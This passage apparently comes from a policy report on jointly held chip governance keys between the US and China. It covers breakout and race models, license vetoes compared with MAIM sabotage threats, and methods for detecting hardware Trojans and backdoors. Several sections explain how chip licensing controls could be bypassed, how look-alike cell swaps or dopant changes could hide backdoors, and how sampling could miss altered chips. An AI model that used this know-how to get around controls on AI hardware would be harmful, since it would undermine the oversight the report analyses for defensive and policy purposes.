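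The temptation to cheat could grow over the course of the agreement, even if both sides complied. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that both pause AI development while their stocks of computing power continue to double every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would take 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. After two years, it would take only 5.7 months because it would have far more computing power, so the leader would have less time to detect the cheating and respond.

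Monitoring can deter a breakout, but both states must be willing to pay for it. In Gan's main example, each state's payoff is 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a breakout that goes unanswered and 1.0 from an open race. A 32% chance of being caught in time therefore makes cheating no better than cooperating, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the response window shrinks, monitors must work faster to maintain that 32% chance, which raises the cost. After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than either state would gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

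A government might find this deterrence far too weak, because a state that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. By Gan's formula, holding that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, and neither state in the example would pay for it. The agreement is also shorter when both states have the same capabilities. It lasts until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, and it can't begin if a six-month lead is decisive.

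Gan's dates depend on the invented payoffs. The model also has no governance keys, so a state can use its entire growing stock of chips in a breakout. Working enforcement keys would keep governed chips out of a secret program, so the time available to respond would depend on how quickly the ungoverned stock grew. Verification-only keys would leave every chip available but could help the other side notice a breakout sooner.

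### Which state would refuse to join

A state deciding whether to join compares the agreement with its chances in an open race. Suppose the leader, which might be the United States, has an 80% chance of winning. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the follower, so it has much more to gain from an agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive to the leader.

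This result depends on their assumption that the agreement treats the two states as equals, so the leader gives up its advantage by signing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that if both states pause, the leader is still more likely to build a superintelligent AI eventually. In this model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of losing control of the AI if it wins, while a state that pauses accepts no such risk. The leader therefore gives up very little by pausing, and the follower is the one reluctant to pause.

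Their formulas show that a leader can be much more willing to pause than a follower. In a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would pause if its rival did, however little it feared a catastrophe. The follower would pause only if it considered a loss of control at least 1.8 times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues call the situation in which the leader pauses and the follower races "Subversion". Gan also assumes that an agreement preserves the leader's advantage. If the leader could expect 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

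Which state is likely to object depends on the rule that the keys support. A permanent cap on the size of training runs would let the follower catch up and then hold both states at the same level, so the leader would lose its advantage. A freeze on all new training would preserve the gap, and Beijing might reasonably see a jointly held key to such a freeze as a way of making an American lead permanent.

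### If losing is not the end

Aarne and Petrie value losing the race at zero, the same as a catastrophe, and concede that this is unrealistic. Most governments would rather come second to a rival than see their country destroyed. Let L be the value of losing. The condition for cooperation becomes:

(1 − P(doom)) × [P(W|D) × U(W) + (1 − P(W|D)) × L] < 1

Cheating becomes more tempting when losing is less bad. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, raising the payoff from losing, L, from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold for P(W|D), the chance of winning at which defecting becomes worthwhile, from 0.74 to 0.61. If U(W) is 2 and L stays at 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.41. Two equal states would then race even if defecting first gave them no advantage, because each would have a 0.5 chance of winning.

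But if losing is less terrible, winning may also be worth less. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very advanced AI would be unlikely to protect a country reliably against nuclear retaliation. An attacker could not test a disarming strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or deliver weapons without missiles. A state that lost the AI race would still be too dangerous to invade. If winning is worth only 1.2 and losing 0.8, the threshold in the condition above rises to 0.78, slightly better for cooperation than in Aarne and Petrie's case. The size of the gap between winning and losing matters more than their choice to value losing at zero.

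Assuming that losing is worth nothing also hides a problem with retaliation. Under that assumption, a state that discovers cheating might as well race, so its threat to race is believable. If losing is bearable and racing is very dangerous, the victim may prefer to do nothing. Gan tests a case in which a race from the start of the pause would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Too much fear of catastrophe can therefore protect a cheat in Gan's model, whereas greater fear always helps cooperation in Aarne and Petrie's.

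### What kind of game it is

Researchers disagree about whether the race is a stag hunt at all. The main alternative is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that both games can come from the same model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The state that develops it first gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a shared cost c if either has rushed. A state that proceeds carefully while its rival rushes has a chance x of finishing first. Rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does if:

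(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the left side is 1.2. Both states rush if the shared cost is below 1.2. Above that, mutual caution and mutual rushing are both stable.

Opposing conclusions about the race often come from different assumptions about c. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula omits catastrophe, so a state that slows down alone always loses security, and defection follows. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that states put survival first and that a race would make great-power war and loss of control more likely. They conclude that the states face a trust problem that cooperation could solve. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared existential risks could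 create conditions for cooperation. Joint keys would be most useful in this kind of game, because they could show each state that the other was being careful. If leaders care only about relative power, the keys would have to make cheating fail.

An agreement that works while AGI seems distant could fail as AGI approaches. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the states collect ordinary benefits from AI in each round until AGI arrives. With the numbers above and c set at 1, rushing is slightly better in a single round. If there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, mutual caution holds as long as its ordinary benefits exceed those of rushing alone by about 0.02. If that chance is 10%, the difference must be at least 1.8.

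All these models simplify the choice between cheating and compliance. Aarne and Petrie assume that any detected violation ends the agreement, but point out that real conduct ranges from refusing one inspection to running a secret data center. They suggest that a state caught in a small violation could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. With shared keys, even an open act may be hard to interpret. A state that refuses to sign an update might be trying to hold its rival back, or it might suspect a backdoor.

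### Promises made before a lead, and chips hidden before a deal

The models above mostly keep each state's goals fixed, but a state that gains a large lead may come to want more. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They find that a large sacrifice made in advance would not prove this, because an aggressive government would make the same sacrifice, wait until it had a decisive advantage and then break its promise. A penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is at least as large as the gain, and AI might make the country so rich and powerful that today's penalties would seem trivial. American intentions could also change with a new government or with the experience of holding such power.

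One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas resembles a jointly held enforcement key. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a place it did not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A shared key could put the chips at similar risk without moving them. Either way, the penalty would be limited to the value of the chips covered, and the United States could build replacements outside the arrangement. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme situations, in which adversaries doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would exploit one. A modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. They focus on what the United States could do alone and leave agreements between countries to future research.

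*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) covers an earlier stage, when governments can still preserve the option of restraint. Developers need a huge number of GPUs to train a leading model but only a few to run it. Once a dangerous model exists, a small reserve of ungoverned chips is enough to use it, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Better algorithms also make any reserve more powerful. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, if research continued, 10,000 hidden chips could do two years from now what would take 90,000 today.

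Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and untracked hardware as difficult to reverse, but considers a government's refusal to accept inspection reversible. Waiting for better relations between Washington and Beijing is therefore risky, because the chips might become impossible to find before relations improve. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it takes effect, so lengthy negotiations over shared keys could enlarge the reserves that make cheating attractive. Barnett recommends that governments begin tracking existing chips now and require location verification for new ones.

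## Whether the power to disable a rival's chips deters or invites attack

If every governed chip needed a license signed by both states, each government could switch off the other's data centers by refusing to sign. Fear of this might stop both from cheating, but it might also give each a reason to act first. No two states have held such a power over each other, so the arguments come from deterrence theory and from a dispute among researchers about whether governments should threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

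### Deterrence and crisis stability

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superhuman AI, distinguishes two ways to deter an opponent. Deterrence by denial convinces the opponent that an action would fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that it would end up worse off even if the action succeeded. If China refused to license one American data center that was training a forbidden model, that would be denial. If it responded by refusing to license every American chip, including those used by banks and hospitals, that would be mostly punishment. According to MIRI, strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate.

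Crisis stability depends on whether either side would gain by acting first in a crisis. Two states that both prefer peace might still attack if each expects the other to attack and thinks it would do better by going first. Nuclear powers have guarded against this mainly through a secure second strike, which means that enough weapons would survive any attack for the victim to retaliate.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the nuclear case into a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than:

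V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the victim's ability to retaliate. If I is 10 and D is 100 (both invented values), a strike with a 50% chance of disarming the victim is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 120. If the chance is 10%, the prize must be worth more than 1,000. The paper argues that the race to AGI has no equivalent of the second strike, so even an enormous expected disaster does not deter a state from moving first.

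Requiring both states to sign each license might make the missing retaliation possible. Refusing to sign does not damage the other state's key, so the victim could refuse the attacker's next license just as easily. In the formula, π would be close to zero unless the attacker could run its own chips without licenses. D would also be much smaller than in a nuclear war and would depend on how many of the attacker's chips the keys governed.

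### The threat of sabotage

The best-known theory of deterrence in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that rivals would sabotage a state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI before it succeeded, and that this prospect would discourage states from trying. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat is real because the largest data centers are hard to hide or put underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. It suggests that states should threaten sabotage if a rival begins an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help. States would start with milder interference and escalate if the rival carried on.

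Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto over licenses as a less explosive version of MAIM, "both literally and figuratively". Each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power, but they don't expect either to do so regularly. The veto would mainly give a lagging state some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Without it, they argue, a state that is militarily strong but losing ground in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage while it still has one.

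A license veto would avoid some of the weaknesses that critics have found in MAIM. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research institute RAND, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project at best, since developers could go back to the last good copy of their model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's essay describes only a handful of tabletop exercises, but in them the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects and never managed to halt them. Refusing a license would be far more dependable against governed chips, which would stop when their allowance ran out. But it would not affect ungoverned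 chips, which a bomb could destroy if the attacker found them.

A threat to use the veto might also be more credible than a U.S. president's threat to bomb a Chinese data center. Threatening to bomb would risk a war, while refusing a signature destroys nothing and can be reversed within hours. Because the veto is so easy to use, it would also be tempting in disputes unrelated to AI. For example, a government might be willing to delay a license over tariffs, even if it would never bomb a data center over them.

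Critics also object that nobody could tell when to carry out a MAIM threat. MIRI points out that AI research becomes automated gradually, so a rival could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. It also finds the proposal circular, because states would need inspections to know when to attack but are supposed to win those inspections by threatening to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit lies. Joint holding could avoid the circularity if chip reports were part of the agreement from the start, but the two states would still have to decide what counted as a violation. MIRI recommends earlier limits that are easier to observe, such as caps on chipmaking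 or on how much computing power a developer can concentrate in data centers. Governed chips could help measure that computing power.

The most serious disagreement is about stability. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to launch one. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation in Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They say MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so a state doesn't need a reliable way to retaliate or even to identify who attacked it.

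Their first reply works less well for a license veto. Data centers are vulnerable to sabotage whether or not anyone adopts a theory about it, but the two governments would have to create the veto deliberately, which would give their data centers a new weakness. To be worth creating, the veto would have to reduce the danger from existing threats by more than the danger it adds.

There is some reason to think a mutual license veto could be more stable than mutual threats of sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate a world of such threats as having ambiguous stability and a high risk of war. It would require security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing advanced models but poor enough for rival states to see and sabotage each other's projects. A license veto does not depend on poor security, because even a perfectly guarded data center would need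 licenses. Barnett and Scher give a low war risk to their preferred alternative, an internationally agreed "off switch" for AI development, but that is a much broader system of monitoring and restrictions, so the rating does not apply to a veto that two rivals hold over each other. An explicit agreement would also help with an objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is that deterrence through mutual sabotage threats (MAIM) works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. According to the same paper, any such deterrence would be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. A license veto would also weaken as dangerous work became possible with fewer ungoverned chips.

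### What a refusal would leave each side

Suppose the United States and China each have 100 units of AI computing power. The shared keys govern 90 of the American units but only 30 of the Chinese ones, because China makes many chips that work without the keys. The table shows how many units would keep running after a refusal to renew licenses, assuming each state still signs for its own chips wherever it can.

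| Who signs the licenses | The US refuses China's licenses | China refuses US licenses | Each refuses the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states must sign | US 100, China 70 | US 10, China 100 | US 10, China 70 |
| Either state may sign | US 100, China 100 | US 100, China 100 | US 100, China 100 |
| Each signs for the rival's chips | US 100, China 70 | US 10, China 100 | US 10, China 70 |
| Each signs for its own soil, in view of the other | US 100, China 100 | US 100, China 100 | US 100, China 100 |

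When both states must sign, or each signs for the rival, a dispute ends with 10 units of working computing power in the United States and 70 in China, no matter who starts it. Neither state gains by going first, which is good for crisis stability. But the United States would have more to fear from a dispute, because China could disable 90% of American computing power, while the United States could disable only 30% of China's. Beijing could start a dispute, lose 30 units when Washington retaliated, and still finish with seven times as much working computing power as the United States.

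The imbalance is even easier to exploit if both countries run the same expiring firmware. A single refusal would then stop governed chips on both sides, and the totals would drop to 10 and 70. Whichever country refused, China would lose 30 units and the United States would lose 90.

Washington would have little reason to accept these terms. The states could make the threat equal by governing only 30 units on each side, but each would then have 70 ungoverned units, which would remain after a mutual refusal and could also be used to break the agreement. Governing 90 units on each side would be more useful, but China would have to put the keys into many more of its own chips.

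### Reasons to act first

The table assumes that governed chips stop working when their licenses are refused. If American engineers secretly found a way to run all 90 of their governed units without licenses, the United States could refuse China's licenses, reducing China to 70 units, and lose nothing when China retaliated. If Chinese engineers did the same with their 30 governed units, China could keep all 100 of its units while cutting the United States to 10. This danger is one of Aarne and Petrie's reasons for preferring verification to built-in rules.

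In this example, the United States would gain more from such a bypass. It would have 100 units after a mutual refusal instead of 10, while China would have 100 instead of 70. The state with more governed chips therefore has more reason to look for a flaw, even if it only wants insurance against a refusal. Its rival could easily mistake that research for preparation to attack.

A bypass would also be easier to rehearse than a disarming nuclear strike. Fearon notes, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that nobody could test such a strike beforehand. A state could test a bypass by putting some of its own chips in a closed room and letting their licenses run out. Bypassing many chips might be difficult if they use Petrie's scattered security blocks, but much quicker through a flaw in firmware.

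Even a false suspicion could be dangerous. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. If Washington believed that China had freed its chips, refusing to license them would seem pointless. It might then bypass the controls on American chips, leave the agreement, or consider attacking Chinese data centers directly, which would turn the milder version of MAIM back into the original. Aarne and Petrie warn that the prospect of a state escaping the rules could drive others to drastic action, and that many states might refuse to join for this reason.

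Licenses could also lapse without anyone intending an attack. Suppose all licenses expire on June 30 while the two governments are still arguing about new rules. The governed chips stop, leaving the United States with 10 units and China with 70. Both governments would know this during the talks, so China could risk letting the deadline approach while demanding more. Aarne and Petrie worry that a signer could extract excessive concessions this way, although they note that some people might welcome the pressure if it forced a leading state to share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules. Petrie's design is meant to prevent anyone from using the security blocks to stop legitimate work, but it could not prevent a state from withholding its signature, because that state would be an authorized signer using its authority.

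Differing expiry dates create another incentive. If Chinese licenses run out on June 1 and American ones on June 30, the United States could refuse to renew on June 1 and have 29 days in which only China's governed chips were idle. A shared expiry date would remove this advantage in principle, but in Petrie's design the allowance is measured in operations, not days, and it returns to zero when a chip loses power. A state could refuse to sign new licenses and then sabotage its rival's power supply, which would stop the rival's governed chips at once, however much allowance they had left.

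A state that expects its rival to veto its next license has a reason to use its chips sooner. It might begin a forbidden training run while its current licenses are still valid, or move its best work to ungoverned chips. Mazarr argues similarly that, under MAIM, a state able to reach superintelligence before an attack could then prevent the attack. Game models give these worries some support. In Root's simplest model of the American and Chinese race, both states choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The situation becomes less stable if the states play repeatedly or can strike preemptively. A license veto would give both states another means of sabotage.

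### Longer licenses and extensions

The easiest remedy is to make licenses last longer. Petrie suggests making them valid for a period such as several days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or carry the licenses to the chips on a storage device. For firmware, Aarne and Petrie suggest licenses that last perhaps one month at first, so that engineers can fix mistakes quickly, and longer as the system matures. A three-month license would give diplomats time to settle a dispute before any chips stopped, and the side refused a license would not have to respond immediately.

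But the same delay would protect a cheater. A state that renewed its licenses yesterday for 90 days could run a forbidden project for the next 89, and its rival could not use the key to stop it. Whether this matters depends on how fast AI can improve itself. David Abecassis, a critic of Hendrycks and Khoja, thought an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. They replied that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. Monthly licenses might be short enough in the slower case, but in the faster one even weekly licenses could come up for renewal too late. Very short licenses would also be dangerous, because a technical fault at one government's signing center might shut down the other country's chips and look like an attack.

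Another remedy is to let one state extend the current licenses or firmware when the two cannot agree. In the example, this would keep all 200 units running through a deadlock, but a state breaking the rules could keep extending its own permission. Adding a third bloc would let two blocs outvote one that was being obstructive, but Aarne and Petrie point out that two blocs could also work together to coerce the third.

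The two states could instead allow each other only one unilateral extension of, for instance, 30 days, after which both would have to sign. This would protect them from a missed deadline or a brief political crisis and preserve the veto in a long dispute. It would not help against a state that had secretly freed its chips from the controls, because that state could wait out the 30 days. Each side would also need reliable reports of which extensions the other had used.

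### Guaranteed computing and exemptions

A guaranteed minimum of computing power would make a lapse less damaging. Aarne and Petrie's permanent basic rules would let chips run freely in small clusters with about as much computing power as malicious users could probably obtain anyway. If this kept a fifth of the governed units in the example working, a mutual refusal would leave the United States with 28 units and China with 76. If it kept half working, they would have 55 and 85. The gap would narrow, and a state facing a refusal would have less reason to panic.

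Such a guarantee could make a separate extension unnecessary if it covered most uses other than AI research. Aarne and Petrie still expect major states to reject an arrangement that could shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely. The guarantee would also have to be in place before a dispute began, which early versions of the hardware might not allow.

Exemptions could protect hospitals, power grids and other critical users more directly. Aarne and Petrie's idea of limiting the veto to research chips would require the two states to separate those chips from the ones that run finished models. If the exempt chips ran only approved programs, a hospital might still need both states' signatures to install a new version of its diagnostic model.

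Exempting these users might even strengthen the deterrent. A threat to shut down a rival's hospitals is hard to believe, because a government would hesitate to carry it out and would risk severe retaliation if it did. A threat to stop only large training runs would be more credible and closer to deterrence by denial. Aarne and Petrie also mention a veto specifically on new kinds of advanced training runs, but say it would be difficult to implement.

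The exemption's weak point is that research is hard to separate from ordinary use. Finished models can help develop better algorithms, and Aarne and Petrie note that a state with more computing power could devote more of it to this work. A data center full of exempt chips could therefore contribute to AI research while running only approved models. An exemption broad enough to protect important services from the veto would let much of the research that the veto was meant to stop continue.

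### Giving up the power to disable

Some strategists would rather remove the ability to shut down a rival's AI than make it safer to hold. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would support the promise with better intelligence about the other side's progress and measures that make an attack less likely to succeed, such as dispersing data centers and adding spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience and does not try to restrict the pace of AI development.

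Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. If so, a state that falls behind will have time to adapt, and neither side needs an emergency veto. If one state could instead gain a decisive lead within weeks, resilience might protect the project its rival most feared.

A joint veto conflicts with the resilience strategy because it makes every governed chip depend on a rival's continued consent. Other forms of joint holding fit the strategy better. If either state can sign a license, or each signs for chips on its own soil while the other watches, neither can shut down the other's chips during a dispute. Mazarr concedes that promises of restraint would not be enough on their own because the two governments trust each other so little. These arrangements would make one such promise, not to disable the other's chips, technically difficult to break.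 They would not stop a government from licensing its own forbidden project, so the other side would have to detect the violation and respond by other means.

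## Tests of whether hidden kill switches and backdoors can be found

Neither government would want a jointly held key in its data centers if the same chips might also respond to a secret command from its rival. A designer or factory could build a kill switch or backdoor into the chip's circuits, the chipmaker could include it in the firmware that comes with the chip, or it could arrive later in a validly signed update. Beijing publicly raised such fears about Nvidia's chips in 2025. Useful evidence on whether hidden functions can be found comes from experiments in which researchers searched for altered circuits under a microscope, and from ten years of British inspections of equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

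### Comparing a chip with its design

Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits a hardware Trojan. Most chip designers don't own an advanced factory, so they send a layout file, which is a precise drawing of every circuit, to a company that does. Somebody could alter the file before production starts. An inspector who has the original file can look for changes by comparing it with photographs of the finished chip.

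In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on chips from four manufacturing generations, labeled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers meaning newer chips with finer features. Moos had designed the chips for a doctorate, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). Nobody could alter the chips after manufacture, so Moos changed the design files instead. The changes affected cells, the small standard building blocks that each carry out a logical operation. In each file, four changes made it look as though a cell had been added to the chip, and six as though one cell had been swapped for another.

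The rest of the team then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip by milling and etching, and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software lined up the photographs with the layout file and compared each cell with a reference image of the cell type listed in the file for that position.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging and analysis |
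|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 36 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 26 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 58 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 40 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, but also raised 517 false alarms that somebody would have to check by hand. Added cells were easier to spot because they appeared where the design called for empty filler. All three misses were swapped cells on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

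Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same photographs to find out whether the misses came from poor images or from swapped cells that looked alike. They recorded the positions of the bright dots that mark a cell's electrical connections, and combined 50 examples of each type of cell to filter out dust and noise. Their method missed none of the planted changes and gave fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one. The Bochum researchers had hoped in 2023 that machine learning would catch what they missed, but this method uses fixed rules that a person can follow.

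They also found that some cells that do different jobs look the same in the photographs, which is a more serious problem. By their measure, the 28 nm chip had five pairs of identical-looking cells, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one pair each, and the 65 nm chip had only close matches. Puschner's team had placed its changes at random, and a saboteur who chose them carefully would be much harder to catch. Dorschel and colleagues used the design of a small open-source processor to show that two or three well-chosen swaps could make the processor treat every program as fully trusted. They did not manufacture the altered processor.

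Sharper photographs would not solve this, because cells on the 28 nm chip looked more alike than those on the older chips even after averaging had removed most of the noise. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two cells of the same width but different function was 0.5 on the 28 nm chip, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the older generations. Dorschel and colleagues expect newer generations to be worse, although they had only one 28 nm chip to study.

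A designer can avoid most of the problem by excluding look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues set their design software to exclude the nine look-alike types at 28 nm, the processor grew by 0.013%, and its speed and power use changed by less than 0.05%. A saboteur could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like a cell that belonged on the chip. The designer has to take this step before manufacture, so it can't help a state that is worried about chips it already owns.

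Applying these methods to a leading AI chip would be a much larger job. The microscope took about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimeter of the 28 nm chip, and the largest AI chips measure around 800 square millimeters. At the same speed, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph a chip that size. The original software would raise about 300,000 false alarms if the rate per square millimeter stayed the same. A government could save time by buying faster microscopes and running many at once. But leading AI chips also have much finer features than a 28 nm chip, and neither experiment shows how well the comparison would work on them.

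The inspectors would also need the layout file, which for an Nvidia or Huawei AI chip is among the company's most valuable secrets. Even with the file, they could not easily tell what the chip does, because it is a drawing of shapes. Engineers describe the chip's logic separately, in a more readable hardware language. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, checking whether a scanned chip matches that description is still an open research problem.

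### Changes that images and tests miss

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that a saboteur could alter a chip by changing only its dopants, the small amounts of other elements that the factory adds to silicon to control its electrical behavior. This can make a component behave differently while leaving the wiring and every other shape on the chip the same, so the chip passes an ordinary inspection.

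As a demonstration, Becker and colleagues designed an altered version of a random number generator based on one in Intel's processors. Its output was far more predictable to anyone who knew about the change, yet it passed a standard set of randomness tests and the chip's own self-test. They concluded that self-tests are good at finding defects but not sabotage. Such a weakness would matter for governance keys because private keys and the nonces in license requests are secure only if nobody can predict them.

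Such an attack would be difficult. Becker and colleagues thought the main obstacle in practice would be learning enough about the chip's design and its tests. When they wrote, all known hardware Trojans came from academic research. Some kinds of electron microscopy can also reveal dopants. Dorschel and colleagues expect good images of a whole chip to be costly and difficult to produce, so inspectors might use them only on the small areas that handle keys and signatures.

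Inspectors can also run the chip and watch what it does, which is cheap and leaves the chip intact. But a kill switch may do nothing until it receives a particular signal. If the signal were a single 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical testing, including measurements of power use, but only as a supplement to physical inspection.

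All these comparisons assume that the original design contains no hidden kill switch or backdoor. If Nvidia's engineers had put a kill switch in the layout file, a chip with the kill switch would still match the file. Beijing has at least as much reason to worry about an American designer as about a factory in Taiwan, so it would need to review the design as well as the chip. Washington would need to do the same for a Huawei chip whose reports it relied on.

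Aarne and Petrie think a chip's logic and firmware are easier to check after the fact than its physical defenses, because mathematical methods can sometimes prove that logic behaves as specified. They propose that designers justify every choice to reviewers from both sides, so that a choice with no good explanation would stand out. Publishing a design is not enough. They cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A very suspicious state might accept only a new design that it had helped create from the start.

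### How many chips to inspect

Detailed imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about 1 in 1,000 finished devices thoroughly and perhaps photographing only some of those. Let *p* be the share of chips that inspectors examine and *n* the number of altered chips. Each altered chip has a probability of 1 − *p* of staying out of the sample, and the probability that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

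1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If inspectors examine 1 in 1,000 chips and 1,000 chips have been altered, they have a 63% chance of examining at least one altered chip. Aarne and Petrie give the same formula and figure, but their footnote mislabels the formula as the probability of sampling no altered chips.

| Number of altered chips | Chance of catching at least one if inspectors examine 1 in 1,000 | Chance if they examine 1 in 100 |
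|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works best against large-scale sabotage. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 1 in 1,000, or 100 chips. A rival trying to shut down even 5% of the data center would have to alter 5,000 chips, and at least one would almost certainly be in the sample. For spying, Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device could be enough to extract a powerful model. The same sample would have only a 0.1% chance of including that device.

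Destroying 100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 million. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered chips among the 100,000, inspectors would need to destroy about 2,950, worth nearly $90 million. At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, photographing 100 large AI chips completely would take one microscope more than 300 years, so inspectors would probably have to limit the imaging to the most sensitive parts of each chip.

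The formula also holds only if inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. Suppose their method has a 70% chance of being able to detect the type of change a saboteur used, which is roughly the share of changes that Puschner's team found at 28 nm. The 63% in the example then falls to 44%, and examining every chip would raise it only to 70%, because a larger sample doesn't help if the method can't detect the change. Sample size matters least when a hidden function is part of the master design, because every chip then contains it and inspectors need to study only one.

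Inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves, since a supplier that knew which chips they would examine could make sure those chips were clean. Aarne and Petrie also propose sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing sites, and giving each customer a random mix of chips so that a saboteur could not steer a bad batch to a particular buyer. These steps would be easier to arrange for new chips, with inspectors from both countries in the factory, than for the many chips already in data centers. A state would also need its rival's permission to sample chips in the rival's data centers.

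### Ten years of inspecting Huawei's code

Inspectors can examine firmware without destroying anything, but they need to know they are looking at the right code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and software tools turn it into a binary, the file the device runs. A company could show inspectors harmless source code and ship a binary made from something else. Reproducible builds guard against this by making the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same binary. Inspectors can then build the binary themselves from the source code and compare its hash with the one in a chip's signed report.

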